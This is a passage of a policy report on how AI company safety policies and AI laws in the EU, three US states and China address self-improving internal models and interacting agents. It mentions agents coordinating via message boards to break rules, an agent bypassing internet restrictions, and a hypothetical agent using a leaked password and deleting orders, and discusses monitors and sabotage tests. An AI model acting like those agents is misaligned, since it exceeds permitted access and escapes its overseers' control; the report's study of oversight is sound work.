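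As Zinner notes, both statements can be true. Basing decisions on expected acceleration also has an advantage, because benchmark scores show acceleration only after the research behind it is done. But Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and its redactions kept METR from publishing the forecasts.

Several of Anthropic's obligations depend on a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold. These include a required external review when the company heavily redacts a risk report. If a trend meets the threshold but no existing model has crossed it, it is unclear whether those obligations have begun. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

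Some of the safeguards planned for this stage are further along. In April Anthropic reported that it had launched ambitious research projects on security. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), by October its automated search for ways around its biological-weapons filters had met its goal of at least matching all the outside participants in its bug-bounty programme. Anthropic graded both results itself. The largest planned safeguard is a system that would log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Such a system might have detected the message boards at OpenAI, unless the monitoring models shared the agents' blind spots.

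### From a duty to pause to a right to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed it to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the capability thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped the general pledge to stop without adequate safeguards. Anthropic argued that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do useful safety research.

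Anthropic still has two commitments to delay. The first applies if it has or is about to have a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. In that case, Anthropic must at least match their precautions.

Neither condition looks likely to hold at present. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the leading US companies are often only a few months apart, so it would be hard to show that no rival is close. The second condition fails if even one competitor is careless. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this does not oblige it to pause.

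According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI also announced in April 2025 that it would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. A rival's behaviour can therefore weaken the promise at both companies, even though the promise would matter most during a race.

Even so, both companies slowed down several times in 2026:

- In August OpenAI paused training aimed at deployment for two weeks and held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability as the main reasons.
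- That month Anthropic also reported that it had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
- In September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Reuters reported that it also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October.
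- In November Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that it also paused general releases of new frontier models.

These pauses set the companies back, and six weeks is a considerable delay when rivals are only months behind. They suggest that companies will sometimes slow down by choice. But the companies decided when each pause would start and what would end it. OpenAI's pauses followed a hacking threshold and security incidents. Anthropic described its November delay as a precaution, not a response to any incident. None of the companies has announced a pause that its policy on automated research required.

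### A fourteen-day wait

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November by Anthropic's chief executive, contains the closest thing to a rule against runaway self-improvement. It commits Anthropic to waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he recommends 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, with an exception for safety work. Amodei calls Anthropic's own measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

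A 14-day wait delays research by much less than 14 days, because the previous model keeps working. If the new model makes research 20% faster, the old one does in 14 days what the new one would do in about 11.7, so the company loses about 2.3 days. With a 90-day wait, it would lose 15. If a new model doubled the speed of research, even the 14-day wait would delay research by seven days. The rule therefore causes the most delay after a large jump in ability, when people most need time to inspect the new model.

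Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer wholly inadequate. He imagines self-improvement taking off and running through six more generations of Claude. The six waits would total only 84 days, and by the calculation above the real delay would be shorter. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Amodei answers that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on its successor at once, and that Anthropic may lengthen it. For now, the wait probably matters more as a precedent than for how much it slows development.

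### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". Gizmodo reported that on 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

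The accord could still make a difference if the auditors publish their findings, since a company that ignored them would have to explain itself to customers and investors. But a signatory can leave without penalty. Amodei himself argued two months later that self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that fails to comply could endanger everyone. He wants legal duties like those in aviation and medicine.

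### No threshold for groups of agents

None of the three policies sets a threshold for what many agents do together. Anthropic's four thresholds cover two levels of chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. According to The Decoder, OpenAI tracks biology and chemistry, hacking, and self-improvement. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has no category for groups of agents.

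The existing thresholds cover some group behaviour indirectly. Anthropic's test of doubled progress measures the whole company's results, so it would capture the work of a thousand cooperating agents as well as that of one. Its threshold for misaligned systems also mentions their ability to sabotage their successors' training, which a group might do. But a group can break rules together without speeding up research, as the agents on OpenAI's message board did.

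OpenAI's criteria may explain part of the gap. The company tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. There is no accepted measure of dangerous coordination, so the risk may not count as measurable even after a real attack. A simpler start would be for a company to test a few hundred agents together, with a shared place to leave messages, before it launches tens of thousands. It could also set a limit on how many may take part in unauthorised work.

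### Measuring automation from outside

Proposals for outside checks start with better data. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for how far AI has automated research and whether people can still oversee it. Its central idea is the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. For example, staff might review all 200 code changes that need checking each week. If agents then raise that number to 600 and staff review 300, they are reviewing more than before, but the gap has grown from zero to 300.

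Some of the metrics are much easier to collect than others:

| Metric | What it could reveal | Effort for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power used for each activity | Growing internal use of AI suggests more automation | Fairly low |
| List of actions AI may take without human approval | A longer list means that more oversight is needed | Fairly low |
| How researchers divide their time | Whether they still spend time checking AI's work | Moderate; time tracking raises privacy concerns |
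| Attempts by AI to subvert real research | A rising rate means that more oversight is needed | Moderate; someone must define and detect attempts |
| Defects in AI's work, by level of review | How much slips through | High |

Chan and colleagues stress that no single metric is enough. AI taking part in more important decisions while the defect rate rises is more worrying than either change alone. They also suggest an experiment in which a company instructs an AI system to sabotage research in a sealed copy of its working environment, then counts how often the company's safeguards catch it. This would test the safeguards, but it would not show whether a model would attempt sabotage unprompted.

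Deciding what to do with the numbers is harder. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that neither Chan and colleagues nor the companies that publish such figures set a level at which automation becomes excessive. Without a limit agreed in advance, a company can see its defect rate double and still decide that all is well. But a limit chosen today would be close to a guess, as Anthropic's repeated revisions suggest. Collecting the data for a year before setting a limit may be more realistic, if someone outside the company sees them.

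Companies will want to keep some figures secret, because knowing how a developer divides its computing power could help a rival, and a detailed account of failed safeguards could help an attacker. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that governments build systems for confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the industry. This would help with the reporting gap that Sarma and colleagues found. Their RAND paper also favours policies that perform well across a range of possible futures. But industry totals would hide a single company moving much faster than the rest, so a regulator would still need the individual figures.

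### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with continuing access to its systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for slower progress. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he wanted evaluators to have access to offices, internal systems, risk assessments, and the training process as well as finished models. They would be free to publish, within limits on confidential and security-sensitive material. OpenAI pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators.

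Letting evaluators watch unreleased models and ask staff about them would solve part of the problem that defeats most outside checks. Evaluators might also notice a warning that staff had failed to pass on. But they would have no power to stop anything, and Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence show that the company can also limit what the public learns.

Evaluators' independence is also a concern, because those who can lose their access may hesitate to criticise the company that grants it. For external reviews of its risk reports, Anthropic excludes organisations that have a financial interest in the company or depend entirely on it for revenue or reputation. Its trust, an oversight body separate from management, must approve the choice of reviewers. These rules are sensible, but they shrink an already small pool of reviewers. In finance, public supervisors have legal powers over banks,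 which solve the problem of access better than a company's invitation does.

More funding could help widen the pool of independent assessors. The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each plan to put $1 billion into independent AI assessment over five years. Together, that is about $400 million a year, a large sum for a field so small that a team of six outside researchers is notable. But a company under assessment would then pay for much of the assessment industry. A levy on all frontier developers, distributed by a public body, would make assessors less dependent on any one company they assess.

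### A safety case before training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes such an argument, with eight main claims. One is that a model is very unlikely to have unknown, severe misalignment throughout its behaviour. Another is that if it did, the company's safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

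If, to use invented numbers, the chance of such misalignment is 2% and the safeguards would fail 40% of the time, the risk is 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8%. If the chance of misalignment is really 20%, the risk with the same safeguards is 8%. Most of the reassurance therefore comes from the first claim, and a reviewer should spend most of their time on it. The same report includes a review by Claude, which is useful as an extra check but can't count as independent.

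Amodei wants companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they train a frontier model or start using it internally, and wants regulators to be able to block either step. The check would then come earlier, when a company can still stop without losing much. But before training, the model doesn't exist yet, so the company would have to base its assessment on smaller models and on how the training will work. In 2024 Anthropic itself considered the science of evaluation too immature to predict how much margin is needed before a model reaches a dangerous level. The company would therefore also have to check the model against its predictions during training, and stop if they were wrong.

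All of this takes time that a competitor may not spend. Amodei proposes that democratic governments help companies agree on common standards and grant them limited exemptions from antitrust law, which normally restricts agreements between rivals. Without such exemptions, a joint promise to slow down could look like a cartel. The exemptions would have to be narrow, because large companies could use safety rules to keep smaller ones out of the market.

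Some people at rival companies already agree about the danger. More than 20 researchers, including Jack Clark of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, published a paper on the intelligence explosion in September 2026. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*, tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that last months. If that is roughly right, companies and governments have less than two years to make voluntary checks binding on every developer.

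## What AI laws cover, and when they begin to apply

Unlike a pledge, a law can bind every developer and impose fines on those that ignore it. Two hypothetical cases help test whether current AI laws cover self-improvement and interacting agents.

In case A, a developer trains a powerful model and doesn't release it. For a year, its staff use the model only to write code, run experiments and generate training data for a successor. In case B, ten manufacturers use AI agents from several suppliers to buy electronic components, and each agent obeys the law. When stocks run low, the agents all order extra to protect their owners. This worsens the shortage, so they order even more, and the price triples. In a variant of case B, one agent misreads a safety certificate and the others copy the mistake, so a faulty component ends up in thousands of products.

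### The EU AI Act and the unreleased model

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates finished AI systems and the general-purpose models inside them. Its strictest rules for systems apply to "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classifies as posing "systemic risk", must test the models, protect them against theft, assess and reduce their risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate individual models.

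These duties begin when a provider places a model on the market, which the Council of the EU's text of the Act defines as first making it available on that market. The developer in case A never does this. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development on models before they reach the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. A separate exemption for AI developed solely for scientific research and development might also apply, but only if "scientific" is read broadly enough to cover building a commercial product.

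Recital 97 leaves some room to argue that the duties apply to the model in case A. Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and guide courts, but they don't create duties. Recital 97 excludes a provider's own model from the rules if the provider uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Under the same recital, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". A lawyer could argue that the model in case A is essential to a future product and poses systemic risk. But the recital also repeats the exclusion for research and development before release.

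Whether the research exclusion covers case A depends on what it means to use a model for research. Lawmakers probably had in mind a model that researchers experiment on, whereas the model in case A does the research itself. A court could limit the exclusion to models under study. Even then, the Act might not apply, because its definitions refer to the EU market and to use within the EU. A company that does its research in California may have no connection with either until it launches a product in Europe.

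The Act still comes closer to covering case A than its focus on the market suggests. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold. According to recital 112, the provider can know this before training ends. However, a developer with no plans to sell the model could argue that it needn't notify anyone. The computing total includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data, so some of the internal model's work counts towards its successor's total. Recital 110 lists "training other models" among the risks that deserve attention. Once a developer sells a model in Europe, it must consider such risks over the model's whole lifecycle. Recital 115 extends incident reporting to incidents that arise from a model's development as well as its use.

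Companies eventually release many of the models they first use internally. For those models, the gap in the Act is only the period before release, but they may contribute most to developing the next generation of models during that period.

### Changes and interactions under the EU Act

Under the Act, a provider of a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A high-risk agent that is retrained every week therefore still counts as the system that was assessed if the provider planned for those changes in the first assessment.

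Suppose a provider of credit-scoring software retrains it every week on new repayment data. If the first assessment covered the retraining, no single update counts as a substantial modification. This sensibly avoids 52 assessments a year. But if each update lowered accuracy for one group of applicants by 0.1 percentage points, the loss after a year would be 5.2 points, even though no single update would have looked important. Agents that write their own tools are harder to fit under this rule, because their provider can plan for them to change but can't know how. A regulator would have to decide how specific the plan must be.

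Post-market monitoring is supposed to catch this kind of drift. Providers of high-risk systems must collect and review information on how their systems perform in use, and correct problems. Where relevant, Article 72 also requires them to analyse how their systems interact with other AI systems. The Act's definition of foreseeable misuse mentions such interaction too. But these rules don't help in case B, because buying components isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

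The rules on general-purpose models are better suited to risks from interacting systems. Recital 110 mentions "the effects of interaction and tool use" and chain reactions that could affect a whole city or field of activity. If all ten purchasing agents ran on one model with systemic risk, that model's provider would have good reason to assess what they might do together. If they ran on five models from different providers, each provider could honestly conclude that its own contribution was small. None would have the data to work out the combined effect or be responsible for it.

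The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025, which providers can follow to show that they comply. Under its safety chapter, signatories should consider whether a model could automate AI research, and whether it tends to collude with other AI systems or fail to coordinate with them. But signing is voluntary, and signatories still assess one model at a time.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

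The Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date is for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The provider of the credit-scoring software therefore has no duty under the Act yet to monitor it for drift.

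### One template in three American states

California's SB 53 was the first American law on the safety of frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York finished rewriting its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026 (law firm alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, which goes a significant step further by requiring independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

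All three laws use the same two thresholds. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and the count includes later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun to train such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the duties apply to these large developers.

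Parts of California's SB 53 would apply to Case A because they cover large developers' internal use of their models. A developer must publish a report on a new model only when it deploys the model, which the full text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines as making it available to a third party. But a large developer must also publish a safety framework explaining how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally" and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of that catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois have similar requirements. Claims that American law ignores models before release are therefore wrong, at least for large companies.

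The laws differ mainly in who checks and when:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state office accepts | Regular |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management and homeland security agency |
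| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 |

In case A, a quarterly summary could arrive after one internal model had already helped to build the next, since Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. The summaries are also confidential, which may make companies more candid but means outside researchers can't use them to spot a weak assessment.

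One New York provision applies even earlier. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the regulator's costs before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. A developer in case A would have to file before training the model there. The statement contains little more than names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. However, the regulator can make further reporting rules without new legislation.

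The same law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, a gap that matters especially for internal models. A public chatbot meets this condition because New Yorkers can use it, but an internal model that runs entirely in another state may never meet it.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The three states regulate catastrophic risk, which they define narrowly. In California and New York, the definition requires a single incident to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: helping to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or an act such as murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human supervision; or evading the control of its developer or user.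 Illinois uses a nearly identical definition.

Faster AI research isn't on the list. The developer in case A has to consider whether the model might escape control or attack someone's computers, but it has no duty to ask whether research is moving too fast for its safety team. A flaw that passes unnoticed through three generations of models would also be hard to describe as a single incident, at least until it led to a specific one.

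Case B falls almost completely outside the definition. If 10,000 buyers each overpay by $200,000, the total loss is $2 billion, twice the limit. But the loss comes from thousands of ordinary purchases, and paying a high price is neither a crime nor an escape from control. If the faulty component injured 60 people, the incident would exceed the injury limit but still involve none of the listed acts. The purchasing agents' owners have no duties under these laws unless they also train frontier models.

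The laws do, however, cover some harm from interacting agents. They exclude harm that a model causes in combination with other software only if the model did not materially contribute. If agents from several companies jointly carried out a cyberattack that did more than $1 billion in damage, the involvement of other companies' software would not by itself exempt a developer. The July attack on Hugging Face involved the type of conduct the laws cover, but nothing published suggests damage near that scale.

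### Who checks the companies' own frameworks

Under the state laws, a large developer that breaks its own safety framework can face a penalty. But the developer writes the framework, and under SB 53 it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause, which the law did not require it to keep.

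This arrangement gives companies some reason to promise less, because the more precise a commitment is, the easier it is to show that the company broke it. New York's law counters this a little by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California's law only requires them to describe their approach.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum EU penalty would be $600 million, and the highest state penalty for one violation would be $3 million, or 0.015% of revenue. The developer could easily pay the state penalty, but admitting that it had broken its own safety rules might hurt it more with customers and investors. In all three states the attorney general decides whether to sue, and the New York and Illinois laws give private citizens no right to sue over violations.

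Illinois is the only one of the three to require independent audits. Each large developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor must describe how far the developer complies with the section on frameworks, assess its internal controls and recommend improvements, according to DLA Piper (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists risks from internal use among the subjects of the Illinois framework, so the audits should extend to case A. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), auditors must meet requirements on competence and conflicts of interest, and companies must publish the reports.

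An auditor could find, for instance, that a company promised to review every training run that AI agents launch but reviewed only half. The auditor would have less to report if the company had never made that promise, because the audit tests whether the company follows its framework, which is easy if the framework is weak.

California has taken a softer approach. SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for "independent verification organisations" that can assess AI risks. These organisations may accept payment from the companies they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one or undergo an audit. Developers have an indirect incentive to do so, because a court may consider a completed audit in a lawsuit over harm, though the audit doesn't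 settle the case. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors.

Illinois companies need auditors from the same day that California's criteria for good auditors are due, so in the first year Illinois will probably rely on firms that no public body in California has yet vetted.

### Federal law and China

The United States has no federal statute comparable to the state laws, only the voluntary White House Accord. State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said California was acting because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so" (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

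Federal policy could still weaken state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and calling for federal legislation to override them. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Only an act of Congress or a successful legal challenge can do that, and under its own terms SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it.

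All three state laws also let a developer satisfy some of their requirements by meeting an equivalent federal standard, if one exists. In California and New York, this applies to reporting serious incidents. Illinois accepts a federal standard only if it requires outside audits at least as rigorous as the state's own, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Congress could still remove the only compulsory audits before they begin by passing a law that expressly overrides state rules.

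China's main rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They expressly exclude organisations that develop or use the technology without offering such a service, so a Chinese developer in case A has no duties under them. Later rules also regulate services. The newest, on AI that imitates human interaction, took effect on 15 July 2026, according to the South China Morning Post. They concern how an AI service treats its users. None of these rules deals specifically with the combined effects of lawful purchasing agents.

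The answers for both cases, as of December 2026, are below. Competition law and product liability may add to the answers for case B.

| Law | Case A: internal model builds its successor | Case B: lawful agents cause harm together | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mostly no before release (Articles 2(8) and 3(63)); recital 97 is disputable | Partly, through each provider's own assessment of systemic risk (recital 110) | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
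| California SB 53 | Yes, for large developers (section 22757.12(a)(4), (a)(10) and (d)) | No for prices; a joint cyberattack might qualify (section 22757.11(c)) | January 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Only if the developer volunteers (section 8898.4) | Only if a company volunteers (section 8898.4) | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, for large developers, if the model is partly in New York (sections 1421, 1422, 1425 and 1428) | No for prices; a joint cyberattack might qualify (section 1420) | January 2027 |
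| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, for large developers (framework, risk summaries and audits) | No for prices; a joint cyberattack might qualify (definition of catastrophic risk) | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |
| US federal law | No comparable statute | No comparable statute | – |
| China's generative AI rules | No (Article 2) | No specific duty | August 2023 |

### Why the same gaps recur

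None of these laws covers Case B, because each duty applies to a particular company and concerns only that company's own model or system. Ten providers can each test, monitor and correct their own agents and still cause a shortage together. Product law has always assigned duties this way, and it usually makes sense, because a toaster maker can't be responsible for everything else plugged into the house. But the house also needs a fuse box to protect against the combined load, and someone has to install it. No AI law makes anyone responsible for monitoring how different companies' agents behave as a group.

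In Europe and China, most duties still begin when a product or service reaches the market. In the three American states, duties for large developers begin earlier and mostly involve providing documents. None of these states requires an authority to approve internal use before it begins, or even to know that a particular model exists.

The size thresholds also miss some companies that fit case A. Lawmakers chose the revenue limit to spare small firms, but it also spares well-funded firms that have no revenue because they haven't released anything. For example, a start-up could raise $5 billion from investors, train one enormous model and sell nothing while it works on the successor. Without revenue, it wouldn't count as a large frontier developer, so it wouldn't need a framework or have to send summaries of internal risk. It would still have to report critical incidents and avoid misleading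 statements about catastrophic risk.

Computing power has a different weakness as a measure. If algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train now would take about 0.7 × 10^26 a year later, too few for an equally capable model to count as a frontier model under state law. It would still exceed the EU's lower threshold, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below that. California's Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions every year from January 2027, but the legislature must then act on them. Compute thresholds also don't account for capabilities an agent gains by collecting notes and tools, because neither requires training.

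The dates matter more than usual because the technology is moving quickly. The first Illinois audits begin 13 months after December 2026. At the pace METR measured at Anthropic, which is 1.9 times the old pace, models would improve in those 13 months about as much as they used to in two years. Many of the models that lawmakers had in mind when they passed SB 315 will be obsolete before the audits begin.

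Some delay is reasonable because auditors need training, regulators need staff, and companies need to know what they have to do. The law firms advising those companies don't entirely agree on how hard it will be to work that out. Levi and colleagues see a patchwork of differing state laws, while Davis Wright Tremaine think the shared template amounts to a national standard in practice. The texts of the laws support the second view on the core duties. Whole passages of the New York law match California's word for word, and a company that prepares one good framework will have done most of what all three states require.

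### Is it too early for more rules?

In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in February 2026, the policy analyst Dean Ball opposes mandatory safety standards for automated research at present. He considers both a sharp acceleration of AI progress and an outright intelligence explosion to be real possibilities, and he says that society mostly relies on faith in the companies. But he doubts that officials could design good standards and thinks they might well make safety worse. Better AI will also change which standards are possible and desirable, so rules written today could lock in the wrong practices.

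Anthropic had all the relevant data and still revised its own threshold repeatedly, which is evidence for his view. A legislature that put a number into law in 2025 would probably have chosen a bad one and then struggled to change it.

Ball thinks it may be a strength that SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave the details of safety to companies. Their real weakness, in his view, is that they provide no way to verify that companies keep their word. He compares this to a law requiring Walmart to publish its accounts without having anyone audit them. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model after SB 53's transparency rules took effect, people were left to argue online about whether the company had followed its own policy. Ball wants private auditors under public oversight, as in finance, and puts the average fee for a financial audit at under 0.1% of a company's revenue. For a developer with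 $500 million in revenue, that would be less than $500,000. An AI safety audit would probably cost more, at least until the profession has established methods.

Illinois passed legislation close to this five months later. The disagreement over verification is therefore smaller than it looks, and the remaining disagreement is over whether governments should also require particular safeguards.

The National Law Review commentary suggests a way to do this that avoids some of Ball's objections. Regulators would forbid certain outcomes and let companies work out how to prevent them. AI systems would be forbidden to escape their permitted environment, enter other systems without authorisation or mislead their overseers, and each company would have to show how its controls prevent this. A named senior person would answer for each highly autonomous system and have the authority to pause it, much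 as brokerage firms must name the people who supervise their automated trading. Companies could also require documented human approval before a model modifies itself or builds its successor.

Officials could enforce most of these rules without understanding a model's design, and the prohibited outcomes are unlikely to go out of date. The approval rule would address case A directly, but it could become a formality if a manager approved hundreds of requests a day on the advice of another AI system. The rules would do little about case B, because none of the purchasing agents escapes, breaks in or deceives anyone.

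Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue against heavy restrictions on different grounds. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and people to keep control of most of what matters. They therefore want policy to focus on resilience, society's ability to absorb and recover from failures that nobody can fully predict. They warn that confining powerful AI to a few licensed companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They do support measures that would help in almost any future, including transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

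This is good advice for case B. No regulator could test every combination of agents in advance, but an online marketplace could limit how fast orders grow, halt trading when prices jump, and keep some suppliers in reserve. The faulty certificate would also do less damage if buyers checked the original document instead of copying one another's records.

Resilience helps much less in case A. Society can adapt to a technology it can see, but almost no one can see the model in case A while it shapes its successor. The argument also depends on slow adoption giving institutions time to respond, and AI companies have adopted AI quickly, as Claude's growing share of Anthropic's research shows. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that faster research inside a few companies needn't mean faster change outside them, and the limits on chips and experiments described earlier partly support that reply. But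 a company can cause harm well before the wider economy adopts its latest model, as Hugging Face discovered in July.

Ball's argument for waiting for better evidence leaves out the delay between passing a law and applying it. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, and its first audits can't begin until almost 18 months later. Europe adopted its high-risk rules in 2024 and won't apply them before December 2027. If a legislature waited until self-improvement was unmistakable, it would face a similar delay, and the improvement would continue in the meantime. The reporting and audit duties that Ball favours could start before 2028 without anyone having to decide what rate of progress is safe, and they would supply much of the evidence needed for a later decision on stricter rules.

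## Who can observe deployed agents, who must report and who is liable

Suppose a furniture wholesaler uses an AI agent to compare suppliers' prices every night. A software firm built the agent on a model from a frontier developer. One night the agent can't open a supplier's price list. It finds a working password for the supplier's system in a public code repository, logs in and copies the list. It also deletes 200 open orders that look like duplicates, and the late deliveries cost the supplier $300,000.

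Ideally, the agent's software would log the login, a monitor would flag it and a person would review the flag. The supplier and the authorities would then be told, and someone would pay for the damage. OpenAI's delays in 2026 show that this process can fail even when one company builds, runs and monitors the agents. Here the process involves four parties, and the supplier may never have heard of two of them.

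### Who holds the records

Each party has a different part of the story:

| Party | What its records show | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The text that went into and came out of the model | Whether the agent had permission to log in, and what happened afterwards |
| Software firm | The agent's steps, tool calls and errors, if the firm keeps them | The supplier's losses |
| Wholesaler | The task and the finished price comparison | The login, unless someone reads the full record of steps |
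| Supplier | A login with a correct password, then 200 deletions | That the visitor was an AI agent, and whose |

Telemetry means the records that a running system produces, such as inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, describe how AI companies collect it in great detail and seldom share it outside the company. Outside researchers have to wait for incidents to reach the press or work with a few old sets of chat logs. Companies have a business reason for secrecy, because detailed logs can prove bias or a privacy leak in court. Developers also don't study all of their own traffic equally. Strauss and colleagues point out that Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for analysing conversations, covered people who used the company's own app but not businesses that reached the model through an API, so it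 would have missed the wholesaler's agent.

The wholesaler may also know very little about the agent it has bought. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents on the market at the end of 2025, including chat assistants, web browsers and office automation platforms. It covered eight kinds of safety information for each agent, 240 items in all, and found nothing public for 135 of them. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with public information on all eight, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had information on one each. Developers had published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents. Only four agents had a system card for the agent itself rather than for the underlying model.

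A developer with an empty entry may still have done testing. The researchers used public documents and correspondence and didn't test the agents themselves, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. Some products have surely changed since. But a wholesaler choosing an agent has to rely on much the same public information.

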